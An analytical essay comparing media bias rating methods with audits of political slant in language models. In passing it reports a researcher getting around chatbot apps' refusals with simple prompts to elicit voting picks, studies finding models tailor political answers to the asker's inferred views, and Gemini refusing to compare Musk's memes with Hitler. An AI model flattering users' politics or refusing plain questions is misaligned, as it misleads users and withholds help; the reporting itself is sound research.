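# Lessons from media bias rating methods for auditing language model slant

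## What news raters and model auditors do

Media bias ratings are published scores of a news outlet's political leaning, accuracy, or both. A handful of American organisations began producing them in the 2010s. Four of these, AllSides, Ad Fontes Media, Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard, have grown large enough that schools, advertisers, researchers and technology companies use their scores. More recently, as people have started asking chatbots about the news, others have begun scoring language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These tests are usually called audits.

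Both kinds of score deal with slant and factual reliability, which are easy to confuse. Slant is a systematic lean of content towards one political side. A newspaper that quotes three economists in favour of a proposed tax rise and none against, and covers every tax story this way, has a slant even if each quotation is accurate. Factual reliability is how far readers can trust a source to state facts correctly. A paper that quotes both sides evenly but repeatedly gets the size of the tax wrong has little slant and poor factual reliability. Raters mostly write "bias" when they mean slant.

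### The four raters

AllSides rates only slant, giving each outlet one of five labels from Left to Right. John Gable and Scott McDonald started it in 2012. The Columbia Journalism Review's profile *Bias Busters* (2025) traces the idea to Gable's worry that search engines and social media were manipulating people's thinking, and to his disgust at that year's presidential campaigns, which he thought cared only about riling up their own supporters. AllSides' *Media Bias* page lists more than 2,400 rated sources, up from about 800 in late 2020, when the article republished as Poynter (2021) first appeared. The ratings mostly cover written online content and leave out television and radio. Readers use them through a news feed that sets left, centre and right coverage side by side, but services to clients brought in 72% of revenue in 2022, according to AllSides' *Ownership Information* page. The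 clients include Newsweek and the Associated Press. AllSides warns that a Center label does not mean a better outlet, since a centre outlet can still leave out important perspectives.

Ad Fontes Media rates news sources for both political bias and reliability. Its Media Bias Chart plots bias from left to right and reliability from bottom to top, so an outlet in the political middle can still score low on reliability. Vanessa Otero, then a patent lawyer, drew the first version as a hobby in October 2016, after watching friends on Facebook fight each other with one-sided articles. In an essay for Poynter, a journalism institute, she recalls that the chart was shared 20,000 times within hours, and that people soon told her it was biased because she was. She agreed, and after founding the company in 2018, she trained a first group of analysts from the left, right and centre in 2019 to rate sources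 with her. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues report in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* that, as of July 2026, the company had rated 94,600 articles and episodes and fully rated 4,770 sources, including podcasts and television programmes. Teachers use the chart in media literacy lessons, and advertisers use the scores to decide which news sites to advertise on.

Dave Van Zandt put Media Bias/Fact Check online in late 2015 as a free WordPress site with no outside investors. The site says he had been encouraged for years to make his research public. Its page *We are proud to be 100% Independent and 100% Human-Driven* gives a total of more than 11,000 rated sources and names a team of four researchers, whom volunteers and paid contractors assist. Van Zandt has the final say on ratings. Each outlet gets a position on a left-right scale and a separate grade for factual reporting, according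 to the site's *Methodology* page. Academics use the site heavily, so one editor's judgement affects a good deal of research. The site cites a 2026 study that found it in 372 scholarly papers, 263 of them on misinformation.

NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100 on credibility and transparency, and gives no left-right score. Steven Brill, the founder of Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, launched it in 2018. ProMarket described it that year as a start-up that meant to fight fake news with journalism, by sending reporters to investigate how news sites work. Its analysts check each site against nine criteria, which NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out. NewsGuard's *Global Leader in Information Reliability* says the company has rated more than 35,000 online sources, while its *Who we are* gives a figure of 6,500 news and information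 websites. Its customers include AI companies, search engines, defence analysts and advertisers. Because advertisers are among them, a low score can cost a site money, and this has made NewsGuard a political target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the company, with about 50 employees, was facing congressional investigations, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered its dispute with the Federal Trade Commission.

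### What a model audit consists of

An audit of a language model needs a prompt set (a fixed list of questions or requests), a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question), a sample of answers, and a rule for scoring them. Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post ran a small one in June 2026.

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) used more than two dozen political questions from an academic study, on topics such as the electoral college, taxes on the wealthy and the death penalty. His system prompt told each model to answer in at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without using the first person. A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. An answer with only a left-leaning position is left-only, and one with only a right-leaning position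 is right-only. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Schaul put each question to each model five times to check whether the answers were consistent.

Auditors choose each of these parts, and a company that dislikes the result can criticize those choices. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the Post's test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude generally has more room to add context. The objection has some merit, because 30 words leave little room for a second point of view. The academic study used the same system prompt but allowed longer answers. But the Post's limit was the same for every model, so it weakens comparisons between models less than claims about any one model.

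The laboratories that build the models also audit them, and they fill in the four parts quite differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording, and an automated grader, itself a language model, scores the answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts with opposite leanings, and quotes the company acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

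Academics have more often relied on the public or on questionnaires. For Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, two answers at a time. The Post took its questions from this study. In Denmark, a team led by Stephanie Brandl tested models from six families in February and March 2026, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots the kind of quiz people take to find out where they stand politically.

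Companies and campaign groups also run audits. Forum AI tests chatbots for factual errors and political neutrality (*Introducing NewsBench*), and one of its studies used more than 3,100 questions, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). By contrast, an exercise by MRC Free Speech America (2025) used only two prompts, one of which asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more to blame for the 2025 government shutdown. MRC Free Speech America is part of the Media Research Center, which Fox News describes as right-leaning.

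Most of these auditors have an interest in the results. OpenAI is grading its own product, the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, and the Media Research Center has campaigned against what it sees as left-wing media since 1987. Such interests don't make an audit wrong, but they are a good reason to want the prompts and scoring rule published. The Post released its code and the Media Research Center quoted its two prompts in full, but OpenAI published only examples of its prompts and a simplified version of its instructions to the grader.

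### How a model differs from an outlet

News raters assess articles that outlets have already published, which are the same for every reader and usually stay available. Reviewers at AllSides can look back as far as six months through web archives. Ad Fontes links each dot on its interactive chart to the article behind it, so anyone who disputes a score can read what the analysts read. Model auditors, by contrast, examine text that a model produces in response to the audit's questions, and perhaps nobody else will ever see those exact words.

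A model can answer the same question differently each time, which makes an audit easy to dispute. Google told the Post that it could not reproduce the one-sided answers Schaul had recorded from Gemini, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings either. A newspaper can complain that a rater misread its article, but both can go back to the same published text.

News raters can also assess the institution behind the text. Four of NewsGuard's nine criteria cover whether a site publishes corrections, discloses its owner and funding, identifies who is in charge, and names its writers. A chatbot's answer has no byline, no editor reads it before it reaches the user, and there is no corrections page where the user could later learn of an error. The company behind the model has owners and published policies, so an auditor could draw up a checklist for the company, but it would reveal little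 about a particular answer.

A model's answers, unlike the text of a news article, can change with how the question is asked and who seems to be asking. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the same political questionnaire under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other settings. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected a model's measured political position. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept the questions fixed and changed only how the asker described themselves. The answers shifted with the asker's stated politics, most of all when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a model's political bias is a "response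 profile" that auditors have to map across different kinds of user.

News outlets are not entirely uniform. AllSides has given The New York Times separate ratings for its news pages and its opinion section, and some news services already show different people different stories. *How Biased is Bing News?* (AllSides, 2026) avoided this second problem by measuring the lean of Microsoft's news aggregator only in two sections that the service does not personalise. A chatbot has no page that every user sees. Auditors can approximate one by switching personalisation off and connecting through the developer's programming interface, as the Post did, but then they are testing something slightly different from the app on people's phones.

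Models also go out of date much faster. Ad Fontes has begun phasing out article scores more than five years old. OpenAI's October 2025 audit presented GPT-5 as the company's latest model. The Decoder reports that by June 2026 the Post was testing GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken those. An outlet's rating can build up over years of articles from the same newsroom, while a model's score applies only to one version, tested with one prompt set and one group of settings. Others cannot repeat an audit that does not report all of these.

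### Rater agreement and validity

A bias score for an outlet or a model is of little use if it depends on who did the scoring. Rater agreement is how closely different raters score the same item. Ad Fontes rates bias on a scale from −42 (far left) to +42 (far right). Three analysts who score an article −10, −8 and −5 agree fairly closely, but if their scores were −20, −3 and +9, the company's rules would require them to discuss the disagreement. Ad Fontes uses the standard statistical term for rater agreement, inter-rater reliability, which does not refer to the reliability of the news itself.

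A score is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures, and raters can agree perfectly on a score that isn't valid. Debevc and colleagues point to an example in model testing. They used the Political Compass Test, whose 62 propositions place people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. A model that picks its answers at random will land, on average, at the exact centre of both axes. So will a model that always picks the first option, if the auditors rotate the order of the options. Neither model holds a political position, but both would get a moderate's score, and auditors scoring the same answers would agree on it.

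## Deciding what a slant score measures

Nobody can judge whether a slant score is valid without knowing what its makers set out to measure. AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check each publish a score they call bias, but the scores measure different things because each rater uses a different anchor. An anchor is the outside reference that fixes where left, centre and right lie on a scale.

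### The raters' anchors

AllSides bases its ratings on public perception, describing them as the "average judgment of all Americans" and holding that bias is "in the eye of the beholder". On this view, an outlet is Left if people across the political spectrum, on average, see its content as left. The scale runs from −6 to +6. Scores within one point of zero are Center, scores from 1 to just under 3 points away are Lean Left or Lean Right, and scores further out are Left or Right. The average has to include every political group because people judge an outlet partly by its distance from their own views. In an example AllSides gives, liberals call an outlet Center because it agrees with them, while Americans on average consider it Left.

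AllSides also publishes a list of what Left outlets are likely to favour, including higher taxes on the wealthy, legal abortion and lower military spending. The list fits poorly with the rest of the method because it describes political positions, and readers could perceive an outlet as left even if it held almost none of them.

Otero and colleagues define Ad Fontes's bias categories by the policy positions of current US elected officials. The median leaders of each major party mark the line between "Strong" and "Hyper-Partisan", and the most extreme officials relevant to an issue mark the line between "Hyper-Partisan" and "Most Extreme". Content milder than the median leaders' positions goes into "Strong" or "Skews", depending on how close it is to the middle. If Republican leaders want a border wall, an article calling for one belongs roughly on the line between Strong Right and Hyper-Partisan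 Right. The officials' positions matter most for scoring the political position an article advocates. Analysts also score the article's language and any lean in what it covers or leaves out.

The published numbers for the Ad Fontes scale are inconsistent. Nine categories of 12 units each would span 108 units, but a scale from −42 to +42 spans only 84. An auditor who wanted to use the scale would have to ask Ad Fontes where the category boundaries are.

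Media Bias/Fact Check defines its economic scale by ideology, from communism at −10, through social democracy at −5 and classical liberalism at +5, to almost no government intervention at +10. A second scale runs from progressive to traditional social values. Each scale makes up 35% of the total score, while balance in news stories and bias in editorials make up 15% each.

Under those weights, an outlet whose news stories promote only left-leaning perspectives can still be labeled Least Biased by Media Bias/Fact Check. If it has centrist views on economics and social questions and neutral editorials, it scores −10 for news balance and zero on everything else, or −1.5 overall. An outlet with perfectly even news and neutral editorials that supports social democracy and moderately progressive social values scores −3.5, which is labeled Left-Center. The score mostly measures an outlet's ideology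 and depends only a little on how evenly the outlet covers the news.

### The Bulwark

Anti-Trump conservatives founded The Bulwark, a news and opinion site, in 2018. AllSides rates it Left, Ad Fontes puts it in the Middle, and Media Bias/Fact Check calls it Right-Center.

AllSides had rated The Bulwark Lean Right since 2020, on the judgement of a single reviewer. By late 2025 the staff were debating whether an anti-Trump outlet belongs on the left, and in December the company put the question to a panel of two reviewers from the left, two from the centre and two from the right. AllSides (2026) reports that they rated 15 headlines and seven full articles and arrived at a score of −3.57, which moved The Bulwark directly from Lean Right to Left. Four of the six reviewers saw it as Left on average, while one from the left and one from the centre saw it as Lean Left.

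The reviewers objected to an article that compared American immigration policy with Nazism, and to another that described Trump dozing off in cabinet meetings, which a Lean Left reviewer thought presented opinion as fact. A conservative who disliked Trump could have written either. AllSides explains on its rating page for *The Bulwark* that it does not always count anti-Trump content as left, but that the panelists felt this content "came from a Left place". That is a fair explanation if the score measures perception, but a poor one if it measures policy positions, because it names none.

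Perceptions of The Bulwark were also unstable. In spring 2026, AllSides ran two surveys in which members of the public rated the site's content without knowing its source. In the first, 381 people gave it an average of −6.57 (*Rating the Bias of Bloomberg, The Bulwark, Telegraph, Reuters, Christian Broadcasting Network*, 2026). In the second, 576 people gave it −1.60. This time, respondents on the left and in the centre saw the site as Center, and only those on the right saw it as leaning left (*Rating the Bias of Straight Arrow News, The Free Press, The Bulwark*, 2026). Each survey used only ten pieces of content, so the choice of stories may explain much of the gap.

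The site's overall AllSides rating is now −3.91, which matches the plain average of −3.57, −6.57 and −1.60. But the surveys use a scale from −9 to +9, and the panel uses one from −6 to +6. The first survey's result, −6.57, is beyond the end of the −6 to +6 scale on which AllSides publishes the average.

Ad Fontes Media gives The Bulwark a bias score of −4.60. *The Bulwark Bias and Reliability* lists 25 articles behind the rating, 16 of them left of zero and eight to the right. "The Distinct Shame of Senate Republicans" scored −11.33, but "Trump's Electoral Forgery/Fraud" scored +6, so criticism of Trump or his party doesn't automatically count as left. Most of the headlines concern events between 2021 and 2024, well before the content that AllSides reviewed, which may explain some of the disagreement.

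Media Bias/Fact Check gives The Bulwark a score of +3.7. It asks readers not to "confuse this with a left-biased source", since the site rejects most progressive ideals. It made that judgment in December 2024, days before it began using its current scoring formula.

Old samples can't explain all of this. The raters also use different anchors, so they can reasonably disagree about the same article. Suppose The Bulwark published an editorial against Trump's tariffs, arguing that free trade makes countries richer. Media Bias/Fact Check lists free trade under classical liberalism, so it would count the editorial as right-wing. Ad Fontes's analysts would compare the editorial with the positions of current officials, and as long as Republican leaders backed the tariffs, they would probably place it closer to the Democrats. AllSides would ask readers, some of whom would see any attack on Trump as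 left-wing.

The Bulwark is hard to rate because attitudes to Trump and to the size of government are separate, and a single left-right scale can record only one position. AllSides' editor in chief, Henry Brechter, told CJR that its system is "too confined to the left/right binary". The company is working on a tool that would show up to about ten stances on an issue.

### What a score in the middle means

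Otero and colleagues give four reasons why content can score in the middle of the Ad Fontes scale. It may argue for a centrist position or for neither side. It may balance opposing positions, even far-left and far-right ones. It may be minimally biased, reporting facts as plainly as possible, or it may have nothing to do with politics.

Very different kinds of content can score zero. An opinion piece urging both parties to split the difference on taxes could score zero, although it advocates a policy just as a piece demanding a tax cut does. A podcast on which a communist and a fascist argue could also score zero. For this reason, Ad Fontes avoids the words "neutral" and "unbiased" and labels the category "Middle or Balanced Bias".

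Averaging makes a middle score even harder to interpret, because opposite biases can cancel out. In an article at Poynter (2023), Ad Fontes explained that several episodes of "The Joe Rogan Experience" have a strong or hyperpartisan right bias and others an equally strong left bias, so the podcast averages out near the centre, slightly closer to it than The Wall Street Journal. Disagreement among raters can have the same effect. Reason magazine scored −0.02 in AllSides' May survey, almost exactly in the centre, although about 40% of respondents placed it on the left and another 40% on the right.

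A language model could average a slant score of zero by recommending a compromise on every issue, giving far-left answers about healthcare and far-right answers about immigration, sticking to the facts, or refusing to discuss politics. It could also answer at random, as in Debevc and colleagues' example. The average alone doesn't distinguish these models. Auditors could distinguish most of them by also publishing the spread of scores and the shares of answers that refuse and that take a position.

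### What a model auditor can measure

Auditors of language models can measure how slanted people find the answers, which positions the answers take, whether the model treats the two sides equally, or whether it shows specific behaviours the auditor considers biased. These measures can give very different results for the same model.

A chatbot could set out the arguments on both sides of every policy question, fairly and at equal length, and still always recommend the Democratic policy. Asked about the minimum wage, it would explain why a rise might help low-paid workers and why it might cost some of them their jobs, then conclude that the government should raise it. The Washington Post's scoring rule would never classify this chatbot's answers as left-only, because each one includes a right-leaning argument.

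#### Perceived slant

Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* argues for measuring perceived slant, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did in their study of American users. Its reasons are that contested political questions have no objectively correct answer to measure slant against, and that people's trust in a model depends on how slanted they find it. The essay also recognises that a model can look neutral by refusing to state what the evidence plainly shows, and that a perception score may reward it for that. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini declined to choose when someone asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society.

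People who read one of the imaginary chatbot's answers would see a fair discussion and a conclusion. Many would probably call it slightly left. Some on the left might call it neutral, as the left-leaning respondents did with The Bulwark in May. But the chatbot's real problem is that its conclusions favor the same side every time, which nobody can see from a single answer.

#### Positions taken

Recording the positions would immediately show the pattern. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, did this before the 2026 midterm elections by asking two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and telling them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.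 GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

OpenAI replied that the test used the developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same study, reports that the consumer apps refused to answer the question, which supports OpenAI's objection. But it also reports that Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones. The forced choice seems to detect a real leaning, though most users won't see it in this form.

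In ordinary use, a model's answers may be slanted even when they state no position. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But when ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers shifted towards the user's own party, apparently through what they emphasised. The shift was small, around a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and counting recommendations would not have detected it.

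Asking a model to rate its own political position can't replace recording its answers. Debevc and colleagues found that models' self-ratings were in the centre, while their answers to individual propositions put them on the libertarian left.

Our imaginary chatbot would get the most left-wing score available, the same as a model that gives only left-wing arguments and never mentions another view. That seems too harsh, because a user of our chatbot at least learns why people disagree.

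#### Unequal treatment

An auditor can also give a model matching requests from the two sides and compare the results, as Anthropic does with its paired prompts. If the model writes a polished essay in favour of gun control and a grudging one against it, full of caveats, it is treating the sides unequally. This approach doesn't need a left-to-right scale, but someone has to decide which requests match, and that can be difficult when the evidence on a question favours one side.

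The chatbot describes both sides with equal care, so it would presumably write both essays equally well. The test would then find no slant unless the auditor also compared the conclusions the chatbot reaches when asked for advice.

#### Behaviours

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation scores behaviours. OpenAI names five, which it calls axes of bias:

- User invalidation is language that dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts. Putting the user's own words in scare quotes is an example.
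- User escalation is language that picks up the political stance in the question and amplifies it.
- Personal political expression means presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage means emphasising one perspective, or leaving others out, where several legitimate ones exist and the user hasn't asked for only one.
- Political refusals are refusals to engage with a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's published rules for its models.

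OpenAI took the 100 topics for its roughly 500 prompts from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. Five of the prompts are about the border. The neutral one asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal one asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one says the country is being invaded. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate what it considers objective and used them to refine the grader's instructions. The grader, GPT‑5 thinking, then scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

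The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models* describes one of the published examples, in which a user asks why the United States pays for "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education. An answer that openly agreed with the criticism scored 0.67, and one that set out several perspectives scored 0.00.

OpenAI's models scored low overall. The older o3 and GPT‑4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT‑5 models scored about 30% lower. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and did worse on emotionally charged ones. When they went wrong, they mostly expressed personal opinions, covered one side more than the other, or escalated the user's language. They rarely invalidated the user's view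 or refused to answer.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. The percentage is of all responses, including those unrelated to politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of the total would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

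Edwards (2025), in the Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias and instead targets five behaviours. In practice those behaviours are the definition, which is reasonable enough as long as readers know it. Training a model to stop giving opinions or using scare quotes is much easier than training it to be "fair". The list also counts unjustified refusals as a fault, so a model can't earn a good score by refusing to answer.

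The bigger weakness is that the score does not show which party, if any, a chatbot favours. The imaginary chatbot would lose marks for personal political expression, but not for asymmetric coverage. A second chatbot that recommended the Democratic policy half the time and the Republican policy the other half would lose the same marks, although only the first favours a party. If either chatbot attributed its recommendation to "most economists", it might lose no marks.

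OpenAI's breakdown by type of prompt provides some of the missing information. Strongly charged liberal prompts raised the scores more than strongly charged conservative ones did. Since the models rarely dismissed the user's view and more often amplified it, they probably amplified charged liberal views more than charged conservative ones, but OpenAI published no score that would confirm this.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated two weeks before the midterms, refers back to the 2025 evaluation and gives no results for later models either.

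To detect the imaginary chatbot's slant, an auditor would need to record whether each answer covers both sides and which side it recommends, if any. The coverage score would show that the chatbot explains disagreements fairly, but the count of recommendations would show that it always supports the same party.

### Different countries and changing spectrums

All of these choices require the auditor to know what the two sides are, and the sides differ by country. A newspaper that defends tax-funded healthcare for everyone is on the left in the United States and close to the middle in Britain, where the main parties have long supported the National Health Service.

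Since March 2025, Ad Fontes has regularly rated foreign outlets against the politics of their own countries. Ad Fontes Media's *Yes, we rate international sources, too* (2026) puts the total at more than 430 websites. Before rating an outlet, analysts study a guide to the country's parties, institutions and media. But the analysts all live in the United States, and Ad Fontes sorts them into left, centre and right partly by their views on American questions such as gun rights and the US Constitution.

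The scores are also no longer comparable across borders. The May 2026 chart places The Guardian and The New York Times in the same box for minimally biased, factual sources, but a zero refers to a different political centre for a British paper than for an American one. Media Bias/Fact Check says its method remains "primarily tailored to the political landscape of the United States", although the ideologies it uses should be easier to compare between countries, since communism means much the same everywhere.

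Ad Fontes can assign each outlet to a country, but the same language model answers people in Ohio, Oslo and Madrid, so no single national spectrum is right for it. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, offer one solution. They have models predict votes on matters that a parliament has already decided, and compare the results with how the parties voted. They then place models and parties on the same two-dimensional map, using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists estimate where European parties stand. This shows which parties a model resembles in a given country. The method covers only the positions a model takes, not its emphasis or tone, but it relies on public voting records that anyone can check.

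OpenAI tested its framework in American English and says early results suggest that the same axes of bias appear across regions. That may well be true of refusals and personal opinions, but it is less likely to hold for asymmetric coverage, because grading coverage depends on which perspectives are legitimate in the country concerned. An answer about healthcare that gives equal space to private insurance and a public system might look balanced in Texas but strange in Norway.

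Political spectrums also shift over time. Ad Fontes ties its categories to current officials, as it already did in its *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021), and trains its analysts to track how the meanings of left and right change. If a party's leaders turn against free trade, an outlet that has defended it for decades can get a different score even though its own position is the same. Because Ad Fontes keeps article scores for about five years, an outlet's overall score can combine judgements made against different sets of politicians.

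Slant can be scored against fixed reference texts. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an automated grader compares the model's answer with a left-wing text and a right-wing text on the same subject, then scores it from 1 (as left-wing as the left text) to 5 (as right-wing as the right text). The two texts stay the same from one test to the next. The midpoint depends on which texts are chosen, so pairing a mildly left-wing text with a strongly right-wing one puts it well to the right.

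Auditors who prefer a moving anchor can save each model's answers and have them scored again a year later, alongside the successor model's answers. If the old answers are rated further left than the first time, the spectrum or the raters have shifted, because the text is the same.

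## Choosing the articles or questions to be rated

Raters and auditors can score only a small part of what an outlet publishes or a model might write, so the same newspaper can look neutral or partisan depending on which fifteen articles are sampled.

### How the raters pick articles

Ad Fontes rates at least 15 articles from a website or newspaper, three full episodes of a podcast or television programme, or two hours of a YouTube channel. Its staff pick articles by hand for prominence, which Otero and colleagues define by position on the page, headline size and, where figures exist, reach. Their reason is that many publishers promote their most opinionated pieces to attract readers, even when most of their output is plain reporting. The staff spread each rating over several weeks. They often take articles from different sites on the same day, so that analysts can notice which stories an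 outlet has ignored.

Choosing articles by prominence over-represents whatever an outlet promotes. If a newspaper publishes 95 dry reports and five furious columns a day but puts the columns at the top of its homepage, it will score as furious. That score is fair to readers, who mostly see the columns, but it would mislead an advertiser who wants to appear beside the reports.

If the scores in the first sample vary widely, Ad Fontes adds articles until the overall score settles. This doesn't help when an outlet's first 15 articles happen to get similar scores. If one article in ten is strongly partisan, a random sample of 15 would contain none of them about 21% of the time (0.9^15), and nobody would see a reason to read more. Choosing articles by prominence makes the partisan ones more likely to be sampled if the outlet promotes them, and less likely if it doesn't.

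AllSides selects articles at random in its new Editorial Review Survey, the method that moved The Bulwark's rating to Left. Staff collect material from an outlet's homepage over several days, then draw 15 headlines and seven full articles. Random selection prevents anyone from picking articles to suit a conclusion, and it gives a small item at the bottom of the page the same chance of being chosen as the lead story.

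A few days of news can be unrepresentative. The Bulwark's sample came from December 2025 and included pieces on Trump's security strategy and his immigration policy. The site was founded by free-market conservatives and might have looked further right in a week dominated by tariff news. Seven articles is also a very small sample. If a site's articles typically differ from its average by 3 points on the AllSides scale, the average of seven has a standard error of about 1.1 points, more than half the width of the Lean Left category.

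Media Bias/Fact Check requires reviewers to read at least ten headlines and five full news stories, which it calls "a baseline rather than a limit". They may read much more when an outlet has a large archive, unclear ownership, inconsistent reporting or a history of factual controversy. They also run manual and keyword searches for signs of political affiliation, one-sided stories and unreliable sources.

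Searching for faults can uncover rare ones that five random stories would almost certainly miss. But reviewers search harder in outlets that are already controversial, so they will find more faults there. Two sites with the same record could therefore get different ratings because one already had a worse reputation.

### Why a model has no front page

The auditor's choice of questions affects the result, because a language model has no homepage or lead story to sample from. If AllSides draws an odd set of Bulwark articles, a critic can draw another set from the archived homepage. But if one auditor writes 30 questions about abortion and guns and another writes 30 about tariffs and free speech, critics have no master list to check which set is more typical.

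For a language model, the closest equivalent to a front page would be a list of the political questions people ask most. Chatbot companies can see these in their logs, but outsiders mostly have to rely on surveys. Сизов cites a Pew finding that only 8% of Americans use chatbots for election information, and that most of these users want to know where candidates stand on the issues. Auditors tend to ask less mundane questions than this.

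A Swedish team tried to imitate everyday use of chatbots before the country's 2026 parliamentary election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes 77 writing tasks, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues such as whether to nationalise schools. Six models produced just over 148,000 texts, or about three for every combination of task, issue and model. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue and compared the results with the parties' positions.

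Five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT mostly wrote neutral texts. Grok differed clearly on migration, crime and gender. When asked to argue for or against a proposal, the models largely did so. A prompt set with many such tasks, half for and half against, will therefore make almost any model that follows instructions look balanced.

### The Washington Post's test

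The Washington Post's June 2026 test used questions much less like everyday requests. Kevin Schaul asked six models 30 questions on divisive issues, five times each, under the 30-word limit, and a reporter scored the answers by hand.

Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results for all six companies, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the models:

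| Model | Left-only | Both sides | Right-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-only answers half the time. According to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), Sean Westwood, one of the researchers behind the questions, said the tools do not, on average, represent policy debates neutrally.

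Google replied that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses, and Anthropic that it trains Claude to treat viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. Neither company disputed a number in these statements. The companies' more specific objections, that they could not reproduce the answers and that few people ask for 30-word answers, are more useful because someone can test them. SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab did not respond. Mediaite also lists OpenAI among the companies that did not reply, so OpenAI's objection presumably came later.

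One of the stranger questions asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. Under the Post's scoring rule, this counted as covering both sides, while a model that only opposed wars of conquest was marked as left-only. The Decoder objects more generally that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

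### Running the test again

A critic of the Post's test repeated it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removed the restrictions in stages, and published the code and data. The share of left-only answers fell at every stage:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same instructions, repeated | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
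| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit clearly matters, but removing the rest of the system prompt made a bigger difference for GPT-5.5. The removed text included instructions to write at a set reading level, avoid the first person, leave out details of the prompt, and not give "the essay" a title.

When the critic tested these sentences separately, the one about the title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level. This is probably because it contains the word "essay", which may lead a model to argue for one side as a student would. Testing a version without "essay" seemed to support this explanation, although the differences were within the margin of error. If this explanation is right, an ordinary sentence with no political content made the models look more slanted.

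#### The fringe questions

For the last stage, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed 11 of the original 30 questions, including the one about conquest. The remaining 19 were each asked five times, giving 95 answers per model.

Those 11 questions had a large effect. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers out of 150, and 36 of them were to questions that the critic then dropped. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to dropped questions.

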